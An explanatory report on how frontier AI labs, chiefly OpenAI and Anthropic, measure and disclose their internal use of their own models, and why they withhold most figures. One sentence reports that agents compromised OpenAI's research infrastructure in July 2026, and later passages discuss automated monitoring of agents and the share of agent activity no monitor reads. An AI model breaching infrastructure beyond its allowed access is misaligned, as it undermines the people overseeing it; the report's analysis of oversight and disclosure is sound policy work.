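# Secrecy at frontier AI labs and outside estimates of how much they use their own models

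## What is internal usage, and how can its scale be measured?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. They sell access to these models and also use them to write code, carry out experiments and build the next models. Internal usage is a lab's use of its own models for its own purposes, whether or not customers can buy access to the same models. Labs publish some figures on their internal usage and withhold others, and outside researchers try to estimate the rest.

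A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. In *The Tokenomics of a Second Brain on Codex*, one user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, counted 295.3 million tokens over 188 sessions in a month, or about 1.6 million per session. The count is far higher than what a person would type or read because Codex is an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. At each step it rereads its files and its own earlier output, so a one-line request can lead to hours of reading and writing.

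Inference means running a trained model. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, cost an estimated $40 million to train and a few cents per query to run, according to figures cited in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a primer on governing the models labs use themselves. Research compute is the computing power a lab spends on experiments, training and other development work rather than on serving customers. Some inference is also research compute, such as when an agent helps an engineer debug a training run.

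### What counts as internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) uses the same definition. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues deliberately omit "exclusively". They define an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks" inside a lab, meaning tasks that materially shape the lab's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include machine learning engineering, training data generation, model evaluations and safety research. A model sold to the public also counts if the lab uses it for such work.

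The choice of definition can change the total several times over. Suppose a lab uses 100 billion tokens a day internally. Its researchers use 50 billion on a model that customers can also buy and 20 billion on a new model that nobody outside the lab has. Lawyers, recruiters and support staff use the other 30 billion on the first model. The lab's internal deployment is then 20 billion tokens a day by the exclusive definition and 70 billion by the privileged-task definition. If the lab puts the new model on sale, the total by the exclusive definition drops to zero, even if staff keep using both models exactly as before.

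Internal usage extends beyond technical staff. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85% of their output tokens on Codex. The models that staff use can also change quickly. The median OpenAI researcher's daily usage rose from roughly $150 in July 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. From the shape of that curve, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If this guess is right, much of the August usage would count under the exclusive definition, but much of the earlier usage would not.

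Charnock and colleagues argue that for most purposes it doesn't matter whether customers can also use the model, and they suggest calling the narrower group "unreleased models". That seems right for measuring how much work AI does inside a lab. Even they have trouble keeping to the distinction. They ask for disclosure of the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, and explain this as a comparison with public models, but by their own definition a public model that writes training code is internally deployed. The privileged-task definition can also exclude a model that the exclusive definition includes. For example, Meta kept a tool called TestGen-LLM to itself and used it to write software tests for Instagram and Facebook, which is not really AI research.

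Internal deployment means making a model available inside the lab, while internal usage is how much people and programs then run it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some writers treat the two terms as synonyms. It helps to keep them separate because a lab could deploy a model to every employee and see very little usage.

### Four activities under one name

Outsiders hear most about employees' use of coding agents. A person starts one or more agents and reviews the results, so a figure per employee makes sense, but it isn't always clear which people and which usage to count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about agents in the company's research organisation, counts every member of that organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its metrics cover most agent use but not all.

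Agents also run during training and evaluation, without an employee using them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. For a coding model, each attempt is an agent working with its tools. On July 20, 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, and reinforcement learning compute dropped sharply. Evaluations also use running time, and some involve real research work that produces only a score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one such test, CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data from a published study. The model has to repeat the analysis and check that it gets the same results.

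Labs also use models to write and curate training data for later models. This work can run in bulk without anyone watching, and it need not involve an agent, so counts of agents and counts of employees may both omit it.

Labs also use models to monitor other models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanies the model, has a heading for automated offline monitoring. A monitor has to read what an agent did, so monitoring grows with agent work, even if no extra research gets done. It may take little compute for its volume, since a monitor can be a small, specialised model. An estimate based on headcount will cover little beyond employees' agents, while one based on chips will include everything but cannot show how much each use contributes.

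### The units

**Tokens** are the most direct count of usage, but a simple count gives every token equal weight. A token from a small model takes much less computing than one from the largest, and providers charge different prices for input, cached input (text the system has already processed and stored) and output. OpenAI compares its departments by output tokens, which excludes input entirely. Token counts also don't measure importance. When OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent tokens by type of task, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. The company says people still set the research priorities, which may fully explain the small fraction. But the fraction would also look small if agents did plenty of planning, because a decision takes fewer words than a codebase.

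**Value at API prices** avoids part of this problem. The method multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by what a customer would pay for them through the API, the interface that customers' software uses to call a model. OpenAI's $600 a day is a figure of this kind. It differs from what the lab spends, because the lab pays for chips and electricity rather than the list price. When prices fall, the same work counts as less usage. Unreleased models have no list price, so someone at the lab has to assign one, which is awkward because outsiders know least about these models.

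An **agent-workday** is eight hours of agent running time, whether from one agent or from four running side by side for two hours. OpenAI estimated that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. This ratio measures running time rather than output, so it doesn't mean that the research staff had in effect quadrupled. An agent may finish in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or spend eight hours on something that fails. Agent hours also depend partly on human hours, since over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

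**Chip-hours** come closest to a physical quantity. They apply to all four activities, and analysts can convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. But an allocated chip may sit idle, and better software gets more tokens out of the same chip-hour. A total also doesn't show which models the chips ran. In one week of August 2026, new security rules restricted work with Astra, and in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of chips it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips, so the total would have changed very little.

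The **share of work led by AI** is closest to what people want to know, but it is the least well defined of the measures, because someone has to decide what counts as one piece of work and who led it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs, along with the allocation of compute and the oversight of agents. A percentage also doesn't show how much work AI did, since the total may have doubled in the meantime. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because having AI changes what work a company does. If a team uses AI to run a hundred small experiments it would otherwise have skipped, the AI share rises even if the rest of the work is done as before. "Useless" is probably too strong, since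 a share that one lab measures the same way every month does show a direction, but shares from different labs are harder to compare.

### The lag between first use and release

Labs use their newest models for weeks or months before the public can, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release in March 2023. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders count about seven months, but they start from the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. The two figures are compatible because a model can exist for a while before staff use it.

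OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. Buck and Anders say the company had kept it secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, by which time a project called Q* existed. This is weaker evidence about usage than the GPT-4 case, because the project's existence does not show that employees had a working tool by then.

Better dates are available for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff a first early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review, and announced the model in April. Maheshwari and colleagues put the gap between internal use and announcement at six weeks or more, while Buck and Anders say that evaluation results came out one month after internal deployment. The longer figure fits the dates. Staff did more than test the model in those weeks. Anthropic writes in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*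 that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with less frequent human interaction than earlier models got. Anthropic limited access to selected partners when it announced the model, so nearly everyone else still could not use it.

Buck and Anders think competition is shortening the lag for now, and doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. They expect the lag to grow if one company pulls clearly ahead, for instance because its models speed up its own research, since it would then feel less pressure to release anything. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* similarly argues that companies have incentives to keep models internal, because automating scarce expertise gives them an advantage too valuable to give up and some uses are too strategically important to expose. Three well-known cases are too few to show whether the lag is shrinking.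 A shorter lag would not necessarily mean less hidden usage, either. The median OpenAI researcher's daily usage apparently quadrupled between July and late August. If usage can grow that fast, six weeks in 2026 may contain far more of it than six months did in 2022.

### Why the amount matters to outsiders

How much labs use their own models is one of the few available clues to how far AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks, which show what a model can do, cannot show its effect on the pace of AI development. Measuring that effect takes evidence from inside the companies. Charnock and colleagues believe a shift of compute and staff towards internal use would be such evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also makes a case based on consent. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that theft, misuse by insiders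 and misbehaving agents can all harm the public before any release, and that people have a right to know what is going on so that they can prepare or have a say. California, New York and the European Union now ask for some reporting on internal use, but the labs still largely decide how much of the underlying evidence reaches the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators a good deal and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

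## What have the labs disclosed about their own usage?

Most public figures on internal usage come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and nearly all date from mid-2026 or later. Earlier, in August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, held 53 detailed interviews and studied internal data from its coding tool, Claude Code, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. But that study was mainly about how AI was changing engineers' work. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, described the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Releases have since become more detailed, though each company still chooses its own measures.

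### OpenAI's figures for its research staff

OpenAI published its most detailed account of its own usage on September 6, 2026. It ranked members of its research organisation by how much they used coding agents. In mid-August, the median member used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At the start of the year, the median researcher had used agents only modestly.

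With a gap that wide, a small group must account for much of the usage, and the median is a poor guide to the total. OpenAI doesn't give an average or a figure for people above the 90th percentile, who could be using $8,000 or $80,000 a day.

Before June 2026, agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the ratio had reached 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, more than tripling in about ten weeks. This is partly because people run more agents at once. OpenAI tracks how many researchers run at least four at a time, including subagents (agents that another agent starts), and that number is rising.

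News coverage misdescribed some of these disclosures. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the $600 as computing costs, but it is a list price. It also described the 3.1 agent-workdays as days of "research output", but they measure running time. The article reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, whereas OpenAI reported that attendance fell for several teams and that one stopped holding them.

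OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by task, using a list of AI research tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The list covers six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, in which agents watch experiments in progress.

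OpenAI also observed that researchers now post fewer questions in one of its main internal channels for technical support, which fits this breakdown. The company knows of no other human-run channel that the questions have moved to. This is decent evidence that agents have replaced some help from colleagues. The record number of experiments per active experimenter in August is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's computing power has also grown significantly since the company began counting in January 2025.

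The figures on whether agents succeed come from a narrower set of data. OpenAI took a random 2% of conversations from January through July 2026 and used an AI classifier to judge how each task had turned out. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose over those months, but they cover only tasks whose outcomes could be checked, which are probably less common in open-ended research than in debugging.

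OpenAI admits in an appendix that it defines "researcher" broadly and doesn't track all agent use, and both affect these numbers. The broad definition could lower the median if managers seldom use agents, or raise it if infrastructure engineers use them heavily. OpenAI attributes the incomplete tracking to how fast its tools change, and doesn't estimate the missing part. If the tracked portion changed during the year, some of the apparent growth may come from better counting, or the real growth may have been faster than it looks. The metrics cover researchers' coding agents, so they seem to leave out the agents that run inside training and evaluation, which may well use more computing than the staff do.

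OpenAI does not publish how it divides its chips, but the shift away from Astra in August makes it possible to estimate the Astra-class models' share. The chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the 59.2% fall in Astra-class chips. The other models must therefore have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as the Astra-class models (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2). That gives Astra-class models roughly a quarter of the chips before the new security rules took effect and a tenth afterwards. This estimate covers only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, and OpenAI had already cut back Astra training in July, so a quarter may be well below the normal share.

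### Anthropic's figures on code and staff

Anthropic first disclosed its usage in terms of code rather than tokens. In *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, it reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines merged to production, which is one reason Anthropic regards it as conservative. Anthropic's system for attributing code to Claude also has gaps, and other automatic tools, rather than people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

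The second headline figure was that the typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines per engineer had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then started to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. They climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the 8-fold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

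Anthropic's other evidence points to smaller gains. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By August it wrote in a risk report that AI made its internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). An engineer can produce 8 times the code while research as a whole goes less than twice as fast, if writing code was never the main bottleneck. Some of the extra code also goes into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

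*When AI builds itself* also gives both the running time and the cost of a piece of internal work, which labs rarely make public. Anthropic had a group of agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour agent-workday would cost about $180. This is only one project, and the agents were designing and testing their own methods, so the cost per hour may be quite different for an agent that edits code or drafts a contract.

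*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published on October 16, gives the closest company-wide equivalent to OpenAI's ratio of running time. By August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working 6 hours for every hour that employees worked. OpenAI's 3.1 covers only its research organisation, while the Anthropic figure also covers people such as sales staff, so the two ratios don't show that Anthropic used agents twice as heavily. The word "interactive" also suggests that Anthropic left out agents that run without a person in the session, in which case its full ratio would be higher.

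Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Staff have responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing. Reading time is an indirect measure of usage, but it is useful because it doesn't depend on prices or on how anyone defines a researcher.

### The three measures and the 26% estimate

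On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of its own results on the three measurements it proposes for frontier labs: AI's share of research and development, oversight of agents, and allocation of compute. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for labs to coordinate on slowing down. Anthropic said it aimed to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

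The first measure produced the best-known number, Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models rate the work. The ratings distinguish work that AI leads from work on which it collaborates with people. AI counts as leading when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

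The 26% is compatible with Claude writing a much higher share of the code, because it can write nearly every line of a project that a person leads from start to finish. Measuring who led may also make the jump from under 1% to 26% look more sudden than the change in the work. If Claude made two fifths of the important decisions on a typical project in February and three fifths in August, the measure would go from almost nothing to a large number. The result depends heavily on ratings near the dividing line, and those come from models in the same family as the ones that did the work.

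Anthropic's mid-2026 report includes some evidence on whether Claude is a biased judge. Anthropic had one Claude model compare other Claude models' suggestions with what human researchers did next. In 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. A judge that simply favoured AI would have done so more often. This is only mild reassurance about the 26% figure, though, because picking the better of two next steps is simpler than deciding who led a project.

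Of the three measures, compute allocation bears most directly on the amount of usage. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But an allocation gives only shares of a lab's total compute. If the share for internal work rose from 20% to 25% while total compute doubled, internal use would grow 2.5-fold, but the published share would rise by only five points.

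### From 8 times the code to 45 times

Anthropic published its next code figures in October 2026 in its Form S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares on a US stock exchange. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, as Infobae reported that month in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

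The step from 80% to 90% may not be growth, depending on which code the filing counts, because Anthropic's leaders were already claiming 90% by their broader measure in mid-2026. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) applies the figure to Claude's code, but the disclosure was about the whole company's code.

The difference between 8 and 45 is more puzzling. Both multiples compare with 2024 and describe consecutive quarters. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, output per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second quarter and the third, after taking well over a year to rise eightfold. Growth like that isn't impossible. The median OpenAI researcher's usage apparently quadrupled between July and late August, and Claude's share of led research at Anthropic rose sharply in the same half-year.

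The wording also changed, however. The 8-fold figure counts lines that the typical engineer *merged*, while the 45-fold figure counts code *contributed* per engineer. If "contributed" includes scripts and experimental code, the multiple could go up without anyone working differently. A few people running very large numbers of agents would also raise the per-engineer average a lot but barely change the figure for the typical engineer. Anthropic used these terms loosely from the start. The opening of *When AI builds itself* says that engineers ship 8 times as much code "on average" and compares them with 2021–2025, while the body gives the figure for the typical engineer and compares it with 2024. Anthropic also labels its chart of the same data as code "contributed", so the change of verb may mean nothing. The later quarter probably explains a large part of the difference, but the published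 definitions aren't precise enough to show how large.

The new figures could also leave an oddly large amount of code not attributed to Claude. When output per engineer was 8 times the 2024 level and Claude wrote over 80% of it, the remaining code was at most 1.6 times what an engineer produced in 2024. At 45 times the 2024 level, with a Claude share of just over 90%, the remainder could be as much as 4.5 times. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are surely not typing four times as much code as before. Either Claude's true share is well above 90% (at 98% the remainder would be slightly below the 2024 level), or much of the remainder is automatic code and Claude's own work that the attribution system missed.

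A securities filing carries more weight than a blog post because a company can face legal liability for false statements in it, but the regulator doesn't check the numbers. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus. Anthropic also has a reason to show investors high figures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", with AI improving AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The 45-fold figure may still be right, but these are reasons to want a definition of what it measures.

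### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs

The other labs have disclosed much less. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. That figure covers code from all of Google, most of which has nothing to do with building AI models. Meta's paper on TestGen-LLM describes a single tool. Both companies track more than they have published. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR non-public information in the first half of 2026 that included their internal usage.

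For SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and the Chinese lab Z.ai, the closest thing to a disclosure is a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The questionnaire also covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute asked whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment, how much safety testing a company requires before such deployment, and which safeguards apply to models deployed this way. It did not ask how much anyone used the models.

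The answers varied a lot. One company said outside tests had finished before broad internal deployment, another said they had finished after it, and a third said only the tests for certain dangers had come first. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, and another required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which requires extra safeguards for models with "Critical" capabilities even during development, and said it had no such models. That answer is now out of date, because in August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and moved work on the model to more secure research environments.

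One company reported that it logs all inputs and outputs from internal use and keeps them for at least 30 days, so it can add up its internal tokens at any time. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other leading Chinese labs do not appear to have published even this much about their internal use.

### The figures that are still missing

The newest disclosures concern pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its trend in November 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Labs rarely share such data, but it doesn't show how much they use their models, because a model's loss is the same however much staff run it.

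Four quantities would help most in estimating how much labs use their own models. The table lists the closest public figure for each.

| Missing figure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total internal tokens | Median and 90th percentile of daily usage, in dollars at API prices, for research staff | Code volume per engineer, as a multiple of 2024 | No public figure |
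| Headcount behind the averages | A definition of "researcher", without a number | About 3,000 employees in 2025, with no count of the engineers | No comparable averages |
| Number of agents | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in the research organisation; a trend in people running four or more agents | 6 interactive agent hours per employee hour | No public figure |
| Share of compute used internally | Percentage changes in some reinforcement learning workloads | A snapshot of compute allocation, September 2026 | No public figure |

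Headcount looks like the least sensitive of the four and would be the most useful to add, since most published figures are per person. OpenAI must have known the size of its research organisation when it calculated the median.

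## Why do labs keep most of the figures private?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly explained why they withhold information. In its September post, OpenAI promised to keep reporting its progress while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". Anthropic explained its decision in November, after redacting most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that sharing "exactly what is driving the speedup isn't the right thing to do". McCandlish called the information "commercially sensitive" and said that publishing it "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story.

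Both statements cover everything a lab might know about its internal AI work. But most of the reasons for secrecy fit how a lab uses its models better than how much it uses them.

### What rivals could learn

McCandlish's defence of secrecy applies to the methods that speed up a lab's research. If Anthropic had found, say, a way of dividing experiments among agents that saved weeks, a rival could read about it and copy it. The defence doesn't extend to token counts, because a rival couldn't learn a method from one.

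Anthropic gave legislators the same reason. Liam Byrne, who chairs a UK House of Commons committee on business and technology, wrote to the company about the METR report on November 27. A week later White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, which "could accelerate other AI developers". White accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Neither White nor McCandlish said whether any of the redacted material concerned the amount of usage.

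In the "usage" category of disclosure risks, Charnock and colleagues worry about two kinds of trade secret: workflows, such as where in the training pipeline a lab uses its models, and uses that competitors haven't thought of. They discuss amounts under "capabilities", where they warn that details such as compute allocation could reveal a lab's research strategy or alert competitors to a new pretraining run long before release. Willison's guess about GPT-6 Astra is a small-scale example. A dated curve of staff usage was enough for an outsider to guess when a new model had arrived, though a quarterly total would reveal much less.

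Some figures are more sensitive together than alone. A lab that published both how many tokens its models process for internal use and how many chip-hours that takes would reveal roughly how efficiently it runs its models, which competitors would like to know.

A rival might also learn from the figures that heavy internal use is worthwhile. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026. A lab that gives such work 3% might raise its share after seeing that figure. But Anthropic published the 12% itself, so it presumably didn't think the figure would help rivals much.

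### What attackers could learn

Past breaches support the worry about security. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Delaney and Acharya argue that a country trying to catch up fully would have to steal models before release, because a released model is already months old.

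A thief could infer from a sudden jump in internal usage that a lab has something new. But that would not help the thief get in, and labs sometimes reveal this deliberately, as Anthropic did when it announced Claude Mythos Preview while restricting access to it.

Charnock and colleagues see the security risk as coming mostly from disclosing details about safeguards, meaning the particular monitors a lab runs, how it tests them and how it protects its models from theft. A few usage figures are also risky to disclose, such as the share of agent activity that no monitor reads, which an attacker would want to know. It's hard to see how an attacker would use the total amount of agent activity.

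### Racing and bad publicity

The worry about an AI race applies more to amounts than to methods, because disclosing a figure could itself intensify the race. Charnock and colleagues write that if a lab revealed it had moved a large part of its compute to internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. They consider the risk minimal overall and suggest that where publication might make the race worse, labs could give such figures to regulators or trusted third parties instead.

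The labs have already published statements that seem at least as provocative as a token count. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. White's letter says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR, which found that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. A rival that has read both statements would probably not change its plans over a token count, but it might if it learned that a lab had taken half its chips away from customers in one month.

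Charnock and colleagues suggest bad publicity as a reason for secrecy, one that labs themselves don't give. A lab that admits to running models with high autonomy or little human oversight could attract critical press coverage and the attention of regulators. Reporting privately to a regulator would limit the public damage, but the regulator might still object to what it read. Charnock and colleagues also mention that pressure to publish may discourage a lab from examining its own practices closely, in case it finds something it would have to disclose.

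There is some evidence that disclosure has these drawbacks. When OpenAI published its usage figures, ITPro ran a headline about researchers "blowing through" $7,000 in tokens every day. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, and within about three weeks a parliamentary committee was asking about the rest. A lab that wants to avoid this kind of attention has a reason to withhold amounts as well as methods, though outsiders have little cause to respect that reason.

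### The difficulty of measurement

McCandlish also wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". OpenAI calls its measurement efforts "still preliminary". A reader of the Redwood Research blog suggested that labs may not know what to ask their staff, or may not have had time to think about it.

Staff surveys are hard to interpret. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey on model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that people are poorly calibrated when answering such surveys. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their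 own work. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast.

The effect of AI on research depends on what would have happened without it. Usage is much easier to measure, because computers can log tokens and running time. OpenAI needed a figure for each researcher to find the median and 90th percentile of daily usage, and adding those figures would give a total. That total would have the same gaps as the median. To cover agents that run inside training and evaluation, a lab would need its chip allocation records. Anthropic evidently has such records, since it could say how it divided its research compute in one week of July.

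Charnock and colleagues did not study the cost of reporting in detail, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a lab has to list its internal models and set up a procedure. They expect later reports to be fairly cheap. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues similarly that companies already know how much compute goes into training each model and could publish the figure right away. Labs have good reason to be careful about claims of acceleration while measurement is immature, but that is a poor reason to withhold a token count.

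### The share sale

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and planned to sell shares to the public in November. US securities law makes a company liable for false statements in the filing and limits how it promotes its shares elsewhere, so Anthropic's lawyers have reason to object to any number they couldn't defend. Neither McCandlish nor White mentioned this legal risk, but it could explain caution about a figure like the 26% of work that Claude led, which is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It would be a weaker explanation for caution about figures that come straight from usage logs.

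The filing also leaves out more ordinary business information. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but that the company doesn't disclose how much it earns through each or how much it pays them. They want the Securities and Exchange Commission to use its power to ask for more information. If Anthropic withholds even these figures, it may have no special reason for withholding its total internal usage.

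A share sale can also force a company to disclose information, because leaving a known risk out of a prospectus creates a legal risk. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's statement in the filing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when AI capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Anthropic warned investors about this acceleration but did not give them a total for the usage behind it.

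### Why labs publish anything at all

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more than these reasons for silence might suggest. Both chief executives have promised openness. Ritchie quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as wanting "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent", and Amodei as writing that "the public deserves to know what is going on". The labs also gain from publishing.

Sales are the clearest reason for a lab to publish a figure. *The work now within reach*, OpenAI's piece about what customers can do with more capable models, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. It also explains that subscriptions and usage-based pricing let customers "spend more as they find more value". OpenAI is in effect presenting its research staff as an example for customers to follow.

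**Recruitment** is a plausible but more speculative motive for publishing usage figures, since no lab says it does so to attract staff. The Rundown AI sees early access to powerful models and large inference budgets as a possible competitive advantage for frontier labs, and a researcher choosing between job offers would notice that some people at OpenAI use more than $7,000 of inference a day. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the company's speedup, according to Brinsa.

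Investors need a reason to fund the computing. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Evidence that Anthropic's own staff get a lot out of its models helps to justify this spending.

**Policy** is the motive the labs discuss most openly. Anthropic presented its three measurements as information the public needs while the world considers slowing AI development, and said it expected its numbers to change if labs coordinated on the pace of development. White's letter to the committee also describes Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI believes that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive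 self-improvement.

OpenAI also says that it wants to "encourage a norm of public disclosure" and help the field move towards shared standards of measurement. This could be sincere and also serve OpenAI's interests. A lab that discloses alone reveals its figures to rivals without seeing theirs, whereas under a norm the rivals would disclose too. The first lab to publish also has a good chance of setting the standard, and if others adopt agent-workdays, they will be using a unit that suits OpenAI's data.

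### Which numbers get through

Labs are most likely to publish a figure if it impresses customers, recruits or investors without letting competitors work out the lab's resources. Multiples, medians, ratios and shares do this well. They show growth or intensity, but an outsider can't convert them into amounts without a second number, which the labs usually keep private.

OpenAI's departmental figures, for example, show how fast Codex use grew but not how much each department used it. *How agents are transforming work*, published by OpenAI, reports that median Codex output among active users rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal between November 2025 and June 2026. If the research median started at 2,000 output tokens a day, it would have reached 112,000 by June. If it started at 20,000, it would have reached 1.12 million. Growth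 multiples look most dramatic where people had hardly used the tool before, and a department with a 13-fold rise could have started far ahead of one with a 56-fold rise and still be using Codex more.

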